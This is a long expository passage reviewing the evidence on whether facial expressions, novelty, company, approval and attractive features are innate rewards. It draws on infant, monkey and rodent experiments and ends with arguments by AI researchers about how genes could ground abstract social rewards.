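Ekman's critics have good evidence that people do not all divide expressions into the same emotions, but this has little bearing on whether expressions are innate reinforcers. People in both societies could dislike the gasping face, even if they disagree about whether the person making it is frightened or angry. Similarly, an infant could find a smile rewarding without knowing that it means happiness.

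Agreement across societies about what facial expressions mean would not show that the expressions are innate rewards or punishers, because children in every society could learn that smiles come before pleasant things. People can also label a photographed expression correctly without finding it rewarding or punishing.

David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham (2009) photographed judo athletes as they won or lost medals at the 2004 Paralympic Games. Athletes who had been blind from birth made much the same facial expressions as sighted athletes. The blind athletes could not have learned these expressions by watching others, so the tendency to make some expressions is probably innate. But this evidence cannot show whether seeing a smile is rewarding, because people blind from birth have never seen one.

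If smiling is innate, there may even be less need for an innate liking of smiles. Infants would soon find that people smile when they are being kind, and could learn to like smiles with almost no risk. Learning what a threat means could be much more dangerous, since an infant might be bitten before learning it. Natural selection would therefore have favored an innate dislike of threatening faces more strongly than an innate liking of smiles. This fits the direct evidence, which includes Sackett's experiment for threats but nothing comparable for smiles.

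## Is novelty rewarding in itself?

Rolls lists new stimuli as primary rewards because they encourage animals to find out what their surroundings offer. Novelty is an unusual candidate because, unlike the sweetness of sugar, it depends on what the animal has met before. For novelty to be a primary reinforcer, genes would have to make the animal value a mismatch between what it perceives and what it remembers. An animal might instead learn to like new things because they sometimes lead to food or company, which would make novelty a secondary reinforcer.

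### Working for something to see

In 1953, Robert Butler shut rhesus monkeys, one at a time, in an opaque box with two doors, one marked with a blue card and the other with a yellow one. A monkey that pushed the door with the correct colour could look out at the laboratory for 30 seconds. The other door was locked. The monkeys learned to choose the correct colour, although the view was their only reward. Butler and Harry Harlow later found that monkeys would keep opening a door like this for hours. Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance* mentions that a toy train was a strong incentive for them and a bowl of fruit a weaker one. If monkeys liked looking out only because sights had led to food, the fruit should have been one of the strongest incentives.

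In *Visual exploration as reinforcement of conditioned bar-pressing responses of monkeys*, Louis Moon (1961) used a view to reinforce pressing a bar. This is a more arbitrary action than pushing at a door, which a monkey shut in a box might do anyway.

Rodents will work for something as simple as a change in light or sound. George Kish (1955) put mice in a dark box with a bar that at first did nothing. When touching the bar began to switch on a dim light, the mice touched it more often. The light might just have made them more active, so later experimenters added a second lever. Christopher Olsen and Danny Winder (2009) gave mice one lever that produced changing lights and sounds and another that produced nothing, and the mice mostly pressed the first.

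Psychologists call this effect sensory reinforcement. It need not involve novelty, because a monkey in a dull box may want anything to look at, and Butler's monkeys soon knew what the laboratory looked like. A better test of novelty's role is whether a sight becomes less reinforcing as it grows familiar, and whether a new sight restores the response.

Siqueland and DeLucia (1969) used sucking to test whether sights reinforce infants' behaviour. For one group of four-month-olds, sucking harder on a pacifier made a projected picture brighter. These infants began to suck hard more often, but infants whose sucking dimmed the picture did not, and neither did infants who saw no pictures. Excitement at seeing pictures cannot easily explain the difference between the first two groups, since both saw pictures.

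The infants may have enjoyed controlling the picture more than seeing it. Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of intermodal proprioceptive visual contingency*, cite evidence that infants of two or three months notice when their kicks, sucking or sounds make something happen. But Milewski and Siqueland (1975) found that one-month-olds sucked less for a pattern as it became familiar, and more again when it changed. The infants had the same control throughout, so control alone cannot explain the increase. Floccia and colleagues' newborns responded similarly to a change in speech sounds. A one-month-old has also had little chance to learn that new patterns lead to milk. These experiments are the best evidence that novelty is an innate reward in humans. However, the infants were working for small changes in pictures and sounds, and few experiments of this kind have tested anything else.

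### Why looking longer is not enough

Far more experiments have measured only where infants look. Alan Slater and colleagues (1984) showed newborns a pattern repeatedly until they looked at it much less, a decline called habituation. When the researchers then showed the old pattern beside a new one, the newborns looked longer at the new one.

The newborns must have remembered something about the old pattern, but that doesn't show they found the new one rewarding. A new pattern may draw the eyes by reflex, as a sudden noise does, or hold them longer because it takes longer to perceive. Animals also stare at things they dislike, as monkeys do at snakes. Infants sometimes look longer at the familiar pattern, especially if they have seen it only briefly.

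Humphrey (1972) studied rhesus monkeys' visual preferences and tried to distinguish interest from pleasure, pointing out that an animal's choice of one stimulus over another does not show why the animal chose it. An animal might find a picture interesting without finding it pleasant. Either interest or pleasure would count as reward under the definition used here if the animal worked to see the picture, but looking at a picture already in view takes no such work.

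### The zona incerta

Experiments on mice and monkeys have linked novelty seeking to the zona incerta, a small region beneath the thalamus. In *A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior* (2021), Mehran Ahmadlou and colleagues studied inhibitory neurons in the middle part of this region in mice that were free to investigate objects and other mice. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain Mechanism of Curiosity Unraveled*, activating the region made mice spend more time with new objects and other mice, relative to familiar objects and food. Inactivating the neurons made investigation shorter and shallower. *Seeking motivation and reward*, a review, notes that changing activity in this pathway affected only the more intense kind of investigation, so mice could presumably still sniff an object without biting or carrying it.

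These mice had the new object in front of them, so the experiment does not fully separate a desire for novelty from a reaction to it. In *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking* (2022), Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues solved this problem by making monkeys seek new objects that they could not yet see. They trained four adult macaques with abstract patterns on a screen. When a monkey looked at a familiar pattern, another pattern replaced it. For some familiar patterns, the replacement was one the monkey had never seen, and for others it was another familiar one. The monkey received the same juice at the same time wherever it looked.

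All four monkeys looked sooner at patterns that led to something new than at patterns that didn't. When three of them could choose between the two kinds, they preferred the first. Both kinds were equally familiar, so the patterns' own novelty can't explain these results. The patterns that led to something new had become secondary reinforcers, with novelty as the reward.

Of 103 neurons the researchers recorded in the zona incerta, 24 distinguished trials with novel objects from trials with familiar ones, and nearly all of the 24 were more active when a novel object was present or about to appear. In 11 sessions with two monkeys, the researchers then injected one side of the brain with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. The monkeys' bias towards novelty shrank when they had to look towards the side of the screen opposite the injection (p = 0.005), but not significantly when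 they looked towards the same side (p = 0.12). A general loss of motivation should have affected both sides.

Signals about novelty appeared in an area of the temporal cortex involved in recognising objects before they appeared in the zona incerta. This area may therefore identify what will lead to something new, and the zona incerta may help turn that information into an eye movement.

Later work suggests that the zona incerta is not specialised for novelty. Korobkova and Dias (2026), in *Demonstrating the ability of GABAergic cells in the zona incerta*, made mice work harder for each successive reward. The mice gave up sooner when the researchers suppressed the region's inhibitory neurons and later when they activated them. Suppressing the neurons did not change how much the mice ate, so it seems to have reduced their willingness to work rather than their hunger. Sharma, Badenhorst and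 colleagues (2024), in *Inhibitory medial zona incerta pathway drives exploratory behavior*, traced a connection from the middle of the region to a brainstem area that controls locomotion. *Zona incerta distributes a broad movement signal that modulates behavior* suggests an even smaller role for the region. Its inhibitory neurons signalled that a mouse was moving, and manipulating them changed the mouse's movements but had little effect on its overall performance. Novelty probably gets its value elsewhere in the brain, and the zona incerta helps animals act on it.

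### Does novelty seeking depend on dopamine?

Many neuroscientists have proposed that the brain treats novelty as it treats food, through midbrain neurons that release dopamine when a reward is better than expected. Ogasawara and colleagues tested this by recording from 32 probable dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra. Half of them responded differently to an unexpected drop of juice than to a signal that no juice was coming, but only two responded differently to novel and familiar trials. Neurons in the lateral habenula, which inhibits dopamine neurons, were also mostly insensitive to novelty.

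The result shows that monkeys can seek novelty while many of their reward-signalling dopamine neurons do not respond to it. Novelty seeking may still depend on dopamine, because the researchers did not block dopamine or record from the ventral tegmental area, which contains the other main group of dopamine neurons. In Olsen and Winder's experiment, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors made mice press less for lights and sounds. *Reduction in the activity of VTA/SNc dopaminergic neurons underlies aging-related decline* links old mice's weaker interest in new things to lower activity in both groups of dopamine neurons.

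Dopamine neurons also respond to new objects that might predict juice. A similar response to possible rewards may explain some of the human evidence. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, people favoured new pictures over familiar ones, and their choices correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine. But the pictures were options in a task with rewards, so choosing a new picture was also a chance to win something.

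### When animals avoid what is new

Novelty is not always rewarding, since animals often avoid it. S. A. Barnett (1958) found that wild rats stayed away from an unfamiliar object in a familiar place, even when the object held food. Laboratory rats were much less cautious, which suggests that generations of breeding in captivity had weakened the reaction.

Children are often wary of new foods, especially between about ages two and six. Leann Birch and Diane Marlin (1982) gave two-year-olds some unfamiliar cheeses and fruits more often than others, and the children came to prefer those they had tasted most often. In a study of more than 5,000 pairs of twins aged 8 to 11, Lucy Cooke and colleagues (2007) estimated that genes accounted for 78% of the variation in wariness of new foods. Like any heritability estimate, this figure does not show that the wariness is unlearned.

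New places can also frighten infants. When Harlow put infant monkeys in a strange room without their cloth surrogate mothers, they crouched, rocked and screamed. With the surrogate there, they clung to it for a while and then began to explore. Similarly, Mary Ainsworth and Silvia Bell (1970) found that 56 one-year-olds in an unfamiliar room explored new toys much less after their mothers left.

### Moderate novelty, safety or information

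The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that a moderate amount of novelty is pleasant and a large amount unpleasant. Celeste Kidd and colleagues (2012) found some support for this in seven- and eight-month-old infants, who were most likely to look away from a display when the next event was either very predictable or very surprising. However, the study measured looking, which has the limitations described above. Berlyne's proposal also doesn't explain why Barnett's rats readily explored a whole new area but avoided a single new object in a familiar one. It also doesn't explain why the same room attracted infant monkeys when the surrogate was there and terrified them when it was not.

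Safety explains those cases better. A new object in a familiar place may be a trap or poison, and a mother or surrogate offers a retreat. Korleki Akiti and colleagues (2022) filmed mice approaching a new object. The mice first stretched towards it with their tails behind them, and only later came close enough to expose their tails. Mice without the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum showed much less of this caution. Threats also trigger dopamine release there. A hungry animal has more to gain from taking a risk, and *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* reports that hunger suppresses this signal and so changes how mice explore new objects.

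But safety cannot be the whole explanation, because a monkey in Butler's box was already safe and could have sat still. The simplest account is that novelty is rewarding and possible danger is punishing, and an animal approaches or retreats according to which is stronger. Dopamine could then contribute to either, depending on where in the brain it acts.

The third proposal is that new things are rewarding because animals value information and new things offer more to learn. Animals seem to value some information for its own sake. In an experiment described by the University of Rochester, monkeys consistently chose to find out at once whether a gamble had won, even though this didn't bring their juice or water any sooner.

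Wanting good news can explain part of this behaviour. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* (Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb, 2016) found that monkeys searched for cues both to reduce uncertainty and because cues that predicted a reward had become rewarding themselves. *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking* found a similar bias towards good news in people. Those who took a placebo sought more information about possible gains than about possible losses, but those who took a drug that increases dopamine did not.

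The monkeys in Ogasawara's experiment could learn nothing about their juice from the new patterns, so information about rewards cannot explain why they sought the patterns. Earlier recordings had also shown that dopamine neurons signal the chance to learn about a coming reward, whereas most of those in Ogasawara's experiment did not respond to the chance to see something new. Monosov, in *Curiosity*, accordingly discusses the exploration of new objects and the pursuit of information about uncertain events as separate parts of curiosity. A broader version of the proposal, in which learning what a pattern looks like also counts as information, fits the behavior of the monkeys and the one-month-olds equally well, but it makes it hard to find an experiment that would distinguish seeking information from seeking novelty.

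### The search for a novelty-seeking gene

In 1996, two groups reported that people with a longer version of *DRD4*, the gene for one of the brain's dopamine receptors, scored higher on questionnaires about novelty seeking. Richard Ebstein and colleagues tested 124 Israelis, and Jonathan Benjamin and colleagues tested 315 Americans. The gene's length varies because one stretch of it repeats a different number of times in different people. The version with seven repeats attracted the most attention.

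Other groups soon failed to find the link. When Avraham Kluger, Ebstein and a colleague (2002) combined 20 studies with 3,907 participants, people with the longer versions scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. They scored higher in thirteen of the studies and lower in seven. Marcus Munafò and colleagues (2008) also found no overall effect of the repeats. They found some evidence for a different variant near the start of the gene, but it would explain at most about 3% of the differences between people. Studies without an effect may also have gone unpublished. In great tits, a variant of the same gene was also linked to faster exploration in one population, but Peter Korsten and colleagues (2010) found the link in only one of the four wild populations they tested.

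Dopamine receptors may still influence exploration. Stephanie Dulawa and colleagues (1999) found that mice without the D4 receptor explored new objects less. *D2 autoreceptors gate vulnerability to cocaine use disorder* reports that reducing a related receptor, D2, in dopamine neurons made mice move around a new arena more, while reducing it in the striatal neurons that receive dopamine made them move around less. These mice may have differed in caution or energy rather than in how rewarding they found novelty, because the test measured how much they moved around a new arena, not whether they would work to reach one. The human questionnaires have a similar weakness because they also include questions about impulsiveness and extravagance. A person can spend recklessly without caring much whether their purchases are new.

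## Are company, approval and sexual attractiveness innate rewards?

Many of the rewards in Rolls's table depend on other people, such as a soothing voice, acceptance by a group, a good reputation and an attractive partner. These rewards are hard to study because other people provide several things at once. An infant with company usually also has warmth, touch and milk, and an adult with a good reputation gets more help. Company and approval could therefore have acquired all their value from simpler rewards like these.

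### The mother's voice

Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer (1980) gave ten newborns, all under three days old, a pacifier that controlled which of two recordings they heard. Infants suck in bursts with pauses between them. For half of the infants, a shorter pause than usual played their own mother reading a Dr. Seuss story, and a longer one played another infant's mother reading it. For the other half, the rule was reversed. Eight of the ten infants changed their pauses in the direction that played their mother. When the researchers switched the rule for four infants, they reversed their sucking pattern too. The mother's voice was therefore a reward, because a voice that merely excited the infants would not have made some of them lengthen their pauses and others shorten them.

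Christine Moon and Fifer (1990) gave two-day-olds a harder task. Two syllables alternated, one signalling that sucking would play the mother's voice and the other that it would not. Of the 20 infants, 16 came to suck more during the syllable that signalled her voice. They had learned that sucking produced the reward and which syllable signalled when it would.

Genes can't specify how a particular mother's voice sounds, so infants must learn to prefer it. They seem to do so mostly before birth. Moon and colleagues point out that the newborns DeCasper and Fifer tested had spent no more than 12 hours with their mothers. Newborns can also tell their father's voice from another man's, but they do not work harder to hear it. A fetus hears its mother far more than anyone else, partly because her voice reaches the womb through her body.

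The womb muffles high sounds much more than low ones, so a fetus hears the melody and rhythm of speech but few of the words. Spence and Freeman imitated this by removing the higher frequencies from recordings of mothers (*Newborn Infants Prefer the Maternal Low-Pass Filtered Voice*, 1996). Sixteen newborns ended an average of 30.3 pauses in the way that played their mother's muffled voice, and 22.2 in the way that played a stranger's. According to Moon and colleagues, newborns also prefer a muffled recording of their mother to an ordinary one, although the ordinary one is closer to what they have heard since birth.

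Newborns showed no consistent preference for their mother's voice when she whispered, which removes the low pitch that a fetus would have heard. Spence and Freeman found that newborns could hear whispers and tell two whispering women apart, but that whispers did not reinforce sucking. The infants may therefore have recognised their mothers without finding the whispers rewarding.

DeCasper and Melanie Spence (1986) asked pregnant women to read one children's story aloud every day for the last six weeks of pregnancy. After birth, the infants worked to hear that story rather than a new one, even when a stranger read it. Hearing a language before birth has a similar effect. Byers-Heinlein, Burns and Werker (2010) found that newborns whose mothers spoke only English preferred English to Tagalog, while newborns whose mothers spoke both languages were interested in both.

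A more general liking for voices could still be innate and help to explain why infants learn so much about one of them. *When do babies develop a love of speech?* (2006) describes an experiment in which 20 newborns sucked about 15% more to hear speech than to hear other sounds. Athena Vouloumanos, one of the researchers, argued that part of this preference does not depend on experience, but the infants had heard speech for weeks before birth.

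Vouloumanos, Hauser and colleagues (2010), in *The Tuning of Human Neonates' Preference for Speech*, therefore compared nonsense speech with rhesus monkey calls. Thirty newborns liked the two equally and preferred both to synthetic sounds, whereas three-month-olds preferred speech to monkey calls. The newborns could not have learned to like monkey calls by hearing them in the womb. But according to *Developmental origins of natural sound perception*, the calls share some acoustic properties with speech, and a newborn might like anything that resembles the voice it heard before birth.

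A better test would use infants who hear their first voice after birth, and deaf infants who receive cochlear implants come close. Derek Houston and colleagues (2003) found that such infants paid less attention to speech than hearing infants did, which suggests that early experience matters. But an implant also conveys much cruder sound than a healthy ear, so the result does not show that the liking for voices is learned.

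### Company

In a still-face experiment by Edward Tronick and colleagues (1978), a mother plays with her infant, then keeps her face blank and motionless for a few minutes, then starts playing again. *Neonates’ responses to repeated exposure to a still face* reports that the infant usually looks away, smiles less and often starts to cry, and stays upset for a while after the adult begins to respond again. One would expect this distress if the adult's responses had been a reward.

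The reaction also occurs outside Western families. *Universality without uniformity* reports that three-month-olds in both the German city of Münster and Kichwa communities in rural Ecuador looked at the adult less when her face went still, and that the drop was larger in Ecuador. By three months, however, infants everywhere have had time to learn that a responsive adult brings food and comfort.

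Some of the reaction appears much earlier. Emese Nagy (2008) tested 90 newborns between 3 and 96 hours old and found that when an adult stopped responding, they made less eye contact and showed signs of distress. *Mother–Infant Skin-to-Skin Contact* reports that one-week-olds looked less at a still face. A newborn has had little opportunity to learn that lively faces lead to milk, so these results favour the view that a responsive face has innate value. But a motionless face is also less interesting, and newborns often become fussy during tests whatever the experimenter does.

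Older infants try to get the response back. Michael Goldstein and colleagues (2009) found that when an adult's face went still, five-month-olds made more sounds at first, and then fewer. Animals often press a lever in the same pattern when it stops delivering food. The infants had apparently learned that their sounds brought a response, which means the response had been reinforcing the sounds. But as in the experiments with smiles, they could have learned to value the response by that age.

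Adults also want company more after going without it. In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, Tomova and colleagues (2020) had 40 adults spend ten hours alone, without email, social media or fiction. On another day, the same people fasted for ten hours. After isolation, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier. Their craving for company averaged 66 on a 100-point scale, compared with 80 for food after the fast. *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* also found a larger effect from fasting, almost twice that of isolation.

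After each session, Tomova and colleagues scanned the participants' brains while they looked at pictures of their favourite foods and social activities. The researchers focused on a part of the midbrain that contains many dopamine neurons. When they defined this area by its anatomy, it responded no more to the social pictures after isolation than after fasting. When they defined it as the spots that responded most to reward and novelty, it responded more after isolation than after fasting (p = 0.01), but not significantly more than on an ordinary day. Hunger may therefore have reduced people's interest in company as much as isolation increased it.

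Even a clear result would not have shown that company is an innate reward, because people may also crave things they have learned to want, such as a phone after a day without one. The participants had had decades to learn the benefits of other people's company.

Experiments on rodents provide better evidence of reinforcement. Marco Venniro and colleagues (2018) trained rats to press one lever for heroin or methamphetamine and another to open a door to a second rat. Given a choice, the rats strongly preferred the other rat.

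Researchers have also found neurons in mice that seem to track the need for company. *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis* reports that adult female mice of all six strains tested sought more contact with a sibling after up to five days alone, though the effect was much stronger in some strains than in others. An hour together satisfied the need built up over the five days.

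One group of neurons in the hypothalamus was active while a mouse was alone. When the researchers activated these neurons with light, mice that already had company sought more of it, and they avoided a chamber where the light came on. A second group became active when the mouse rejoined its sibling, and mice preferred a chamber where the light activated these neurons. Activity in the first group was therefore a punisher and activity in the second a reward, by the same test researchers used for the sweet and bitter areas of the cortex. These two groups resemble the hunger circuits, in which one group of neurons promotes eating and another suppresses it. *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation* found that activating dopamine neurons in another region, the brainstem, also made mice prefer company.

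Touch may have been much of what the isolated mice wanted. In a test inspired by Harlow's surrogates, isolated mice of the most sociable strain ran 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth. Afterwards, they sought less contact with their siblings, but running through a bare tunnel had no such effect. The cloth also reduced activity in more than 90% of the neurons that had been active during isolation. If company satisfies mice mainly by providing touch, genes may not need to specify a separate reward for company. But the cloth excited only about a third of the neurons that responded to reunion, so it was not a complete substitute for a sibling.

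All of these mice had lived with other mice before the experiments, so the strains may have differed in how readily they learned to value company. In the missing experiment, researchers would raise a mammal without companions, feed it by machine, and test whether it will work for company the first time company is available.

Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese (1969) did something similar with newly hatched chicks and ducklings. Young birds of these species follow a conspicuous moving object, normally their mother, and become attached to it. Birds with no experience of companions learned to step on a pedal that turned on a flashing light, which could become a companion for them. However, a flashing light is only a very crude substitute for a mother.

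### Approval, reputation and status

Rolls lists group acceptance and reputation as primary rewards and suggests that a social greeting might indicate acceptance. He also lists power, status and wealth, reasoning that women may benefit from a partner with resources for their children and that men with resources attract women.

Keise Izuma and colleagues (2008) scanned 19 people while they won money by gambling, and again while they read what they believed were strangers' favourable opinions of them. Money and praise activated overlapping parts of the striatum. This overlap does not show that the value of approval is innate, because people learn the value of money, though some neuroscientists have treated brain responses to praise as evidence that approval is a basic reward.

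B. F. Skinner (1953) thought approval was a secondary reinforcer. Parents are more likely to give a child food, toys and hugs when they approve of it, and to punish it when they disapprove. Because approval comes before many other rewards, it should become a generalised reinforcer, like money.

Ivar Lovaas and colleagues (1966) showed that a word of praise can become rewarding through its link with food. The four-year-old twins they studied, diagnosed at the time with schizophrenia, did not respond to the word "good". Merely saying the word before giving them food had little effect. The researchers then taught the twins that "good" meant food was available, and the twins began to press a bar to hear it, as long as food sometimes followed. The experiment does not show that other children learn to value praise like this. Most children may start with a liking for approval that these twins lacked.

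A child who values approval only because it leads to other rewards should not want it less after a few minutes of receiving it. Jacob Gewirtz and Donald Baer (1958) tested this with a game in which children dropped marbles into either of two holes. An adult said things like "good" whenever the children used the hole they had used less at first. This approval changed the children's choices most after they had spent 20 minutes alone, and least after 20 minutes of praise and attention. Approval therefore seemed to work like food, which is more rewarding to a hungry animal. However, Richard Walters and Edward Ray (1960) argued that being left alone had made the children anxious, and that anxiety made them respond more to the adult. The children who had already received plenty of praise may also have stopped taking it seriously.

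Adults dislike rejection even when acceptance does them no good. Ilja van Beest and Kipling Williams (2006) had people play a computer game in which the other players stopped throwing the ball to some of them. The excluded players felt worse than the included ones even when every catch cost them money. This is hard to explain if people want acceptance only for what it brings them in that situation. But people may have learned over many years to value acceptance, and may still value it in a game where it gains them nothing.

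Infants respond to an approving tone of voice before they understand words of praise. Anne Fernald (1993) played five-month-olds from English-speaking homes recordings of mothers expressing approval or disapproval. The infants looked happier when they heard the approving voices, even in German and Italian, though not in Japanese. They may have been born liking the melody of approval, or they may have learned to like it because their own parents used similar melodies while feeding and cuddling them.

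Monkeys also respond to status. Robert Deaner and colleagues (2005) let male rhesus monkeys choose between juice alone and juice with a picture. The monkeys gave up some juice to see the faces of high-ranking males, but needed extra juice to look at low-ranking ones. They knew the animals in the pictures, so they must have learned which ones ranked high. They may also have been watching dangerous rivals. The experiment shows that monkeys value seeing high-ranking males, but it doesn't show that they value having a high rank themselves.

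The evidence that approval and status are primary reinforcers is weak. A clear test would require a child for whom approval has never predicted anything else, and no researcher could ethically raise one. It is also unclear what such a child should respond to, because approval, unlike sweetness, has no single sensory cue that people could be born responding to.

### Attractive faces

Alan Slater and colleagues (1998) showed pairs of photographs of women's faces to newborns who were, on average, less than three days old. The newborns looked longer at the face in each pair that adults had rated as more attractive. In later experiments, the preference disappeared when the faces were upside down, so it probably did not come from simple differences in brightness.

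However, the newborns had already seen several real faces. Attractive faces tend to be close to the average of many faces, so an infant that mentally averages the faces it has seen might find attractive ones easier to perceive. A few days could be enough for this, since newborns' preference for their mother's face shows that they can learn a face within hours. Testing infants before they have seen any faces would help to settle whether the preference is innate.

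Older infants' behaviour provides some evidence that attractive faces are rewarding. Judith Langlois and colleagues (1990) had a stranger wear a realistic mask that was either attractive or unattractive. One-year-olds were more cheerful and played more when she wore the attractive one. But infants' preferences do not always match the features in Rolls's table. Curtis Samuels and colleagues (1994) found that infants looked longer at attractive faces but not at more symmetrical ones.

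Infants' preference for these faces is probably not sexual. Paul Quinn and colleagues (2008) found that infants of three to four months also looked longer at cat faces that adults found attractive. Adults can judge a face beautiful without wanting to keep looking at it. Itzhak Aharon and colleagues (2001) asked young heterosexual men to rate photographs and let them press keys to keep each one on the screen. They rated both beautiful men and beautiful women highly, but worked only to keep looking at the women. Sexual attraction of this kind develops long after birth, when a person has seen thousands of faces and heard many opinions about them.

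### The waist-to-hip ratio

Rolls's table also lists a low waist-to-hip ratio (waist circumference divided by hip circumference) in women. Devendra Singh (1993) showed American men line drawings of women who varied in weight and had ratios from 0.7 to 1.0. The men preferred women of normal weight with a ratio of 0.7. Singh argued that natural selection favoured this preference because a low ratio indicates youth, health and fertility.

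Douglas Yu and Glenn Shepard (1998) showed Singh's drawings to Matsigenka men in an isolated village in the Peruvian Amazon. These men preferred heavier women and, among women of similar weight, those with a higher waist-to-hip ratio. They thought the women with narrow waists looked as if they had recently been ill. Men from communities with more contact with the outside world had preferences closer to those of Americans, and Yu and Shepard suggested that Western media had spread the taste for narrow waists.

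Adam Wetsman and Frank Marlowe (1999) also found that Hadza men in Tanzania preferred heavier women, and that waist-to-hip ratio made no clear difference to them. Men whose families sometimes go hungry have good reason to care more about a woman's weight than about this ratio.

Critics of the drawings have objected that narrowing a woman's waist also makes her look thinner, so men who like heavier women may seem to dislike low ratios. Lawrence Sugiyama (2004) added that women in such societies often have higher ratios than American women, so the drawings may have looked strange. When he took local body shapes and weight into account, Shiwiar men in Ecuador preferred ratios lower than the local average.

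The drawings also showed women only from the front, which hides the buttocks. Marlowe and colleagues (2005) therefore repeated the test with drawings from the side. The Hadza now preferred a lower ratio than Americans did, so the two groups may disagree less about real women than the earlier studies suggested. Even so, the evidence does not support an innate preference for a fixed ratio of 0.7. Men could instead innately prefer a ratio somewhat below the local average, but they would have to learn that average.

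Johan Karremans and colleagues (2010) tested whether men need to see women's bodies to develop a preference for a low waist-to-hip ratio. Nineteen Dutch men who had been blind from birth felt two mannequins, one with a ratio of 0.70 and the other with a ratio of 0.84. They rated the first as more attractive, although their preference was weaker than that of sighted men. Pictures in magazines and films can't have taught them this directly. But the men had grown up among people who admire narrow waists and talk about them, and some had presumably learned from touching their partners. A study of blind men in a society where sighted men prefer higher ratios would help to show whether the preference is innate or learned.

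Experiments on other mammals show that sexual attraction can depend heavily on learning. Keith Kendrick and colleagues (1998) had goats raise newborn lambs and sheep raise newborn goats. When the males grew up, they preferred to mate with females of their foster mother's species, even after living for years with their own. Fostering changed which species they wanted to mate with but not whether they wanted to mate. In people too, genes could make sexual contact rewarding while experience determines much of what they find attractive.

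## How could genes specify a reward as abstract as being liked?

Sugar activates the same kind of taste cell in everyone, so genes can make sweetness rewarding by connecting those cells to the right nerve pathway. No receptor detects being liked. A woman may infer from a smile, an email or a remark that a friend passes on that a colleague likes her, but the same smile could instead be mocking. If being liked is a primary reinforcer, genes must somehow make a reward depend on what a person believes about someone else's feelings.

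### The grounding problem

There is a simple argument that genes cannot do this directly:

1. A reward needs a detector. Something in the brain must be active when the rewarding thing happens and mostly inactive when it does not.
2. "She admires me" is a learned concept, built from years of experience with people and language.
3. The neurons that represent a learned concept depend on that experience, so the pattern differs from person to person.
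4. Genes are in place before the learning happens, so they cannot contain instructions for connecting that particular pattern to reward.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, calls this a symbol grounding problem, a term from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked how abstract symbols connect to things in the world. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines that an acquaintance called Rita says something about politics that implies he is stupid. The remark hurts only because he has learned about Rita, politics and what people imply. Learning alone does not explain the pain, because the brain needs a signal that marks some thoughts as good or bad to learn that such remarks are painful, and something must produce that signal.

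Byrnes's version of the argument relies on a division of the brain that he explains in *Two subsystems*. The "learning subsystem" includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. In his view, its connections start out random and become useful through experience. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify in detail, including those that produce primary rewards. It also does some simple sensory processing of its own. For example, a mouse's brainstem can detect an expanding dark shape overhead without relying on what the visual cortex has learned.

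A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. An account of the theory in the magazine Asterisk cites this as evidence, because one would expect it if genes specify these regions in more detail. But the division between the subsystems is probably too sharp. Byrnes puts the amygdala in the learning subsystem, yet part of it contributes to mice's avoidance of a fox odour, which appears to be unlearned.

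The AI researcher Alex Turner drew a stronger conclusion in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He compared genes to a programmer who wants an artificial neural network to value trees but can't tell before training which part of the network will represent them. He inferred that genes cannot specify a circuit that detects when people are thinking about their family, or when they think someone has higher status than they do. In his view, genes must instead influence such values indirectly, through simpler rewards and the way the brain learns.

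The third step of the argument is the easiest to question, because some learned concepts occupy predictable places in the brain. Literate people recognise written words using roughly the same patch of cortex, although writing is too recent for genes to have evolved for it. Turner objected that people blind from birth use their cortex very differently but still care about other people. A predictable region would also be too coarse, because, as Byrnes points out, hearing that one person finds you cute probably involves the same regions as hearing it about another, but the two can feel very different.

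Other readers proposed ways for genes to locate a concept wherever it forms in the brain. One suggested that genes could specify a few typical examples of the concept, and the brain would then identify the neurons that respond most strongly to them. Another pointed out that animals had circuits for regulating hunger, fear and sex long before they had a cortex. If the cortex learns to predict the state of the body, its concept of a dangerous man would naturally become connected to the older fear circuits. Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older circuits, but asked for evidence that they give genes access to abstract concepts.

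*The heritability of human values* also uses behaviour genetics to challenge the wider theory that Turner's argument is part of. But mathematical skill seems to be heritable too, and that doesn't mean genes contain mathematics. Turner first put the chance that genes can access several interesting kinds of thought at about 4%, but he raised it to 30% in October 2024 because of gradient routing, a method for making artificial networks learn particular things in chosen parts of the network.

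### A simple cue in place of the concept

Genes could specify a reward for something simpler that usually accompanies being liked, such as a smile, a warm voice or eye contact. Turner accepts that this is possible, because the nerve cells that leave the eye are in predictable places, so a circuit connected to them could detect a cute face. Newborns' tendency to look at faces suggests that humans have at least one detector of roughly this complexity.

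A cue of this kind may reward rats for helping each other. Cristina Márquez and colleagues (2015) let rats choose between a side of a maze where only they received food and a side where a partner received food too. The rats tended to choose the second. Byrnes suggests in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that rats may squeak in a certain way when they are happy, and that this squeak, rather than anything as abstract as helping a companion, may be the primary reward.

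A simple detector makes mistakes. For example, a smile detector would respond to a false smile and miss a letter of praise. The letter could still become rewarding if similar letters had come before real smiles, but it would then be a secondary reinforcer.

### A crude detector and a learned category

A newly hatched chick needs to stay near its mother, but genes can't specify what one particular hen looks like. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes two processes that together solve this problem. Chicks that have never seen anything tend to approach objects that resemble a hen. Then, through a kind of learning called imprinting, they learn the features of whatever conspicuous object they see and come to prefer it to others. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* reports that 15 minutes of exposure can be enough for imprinting.

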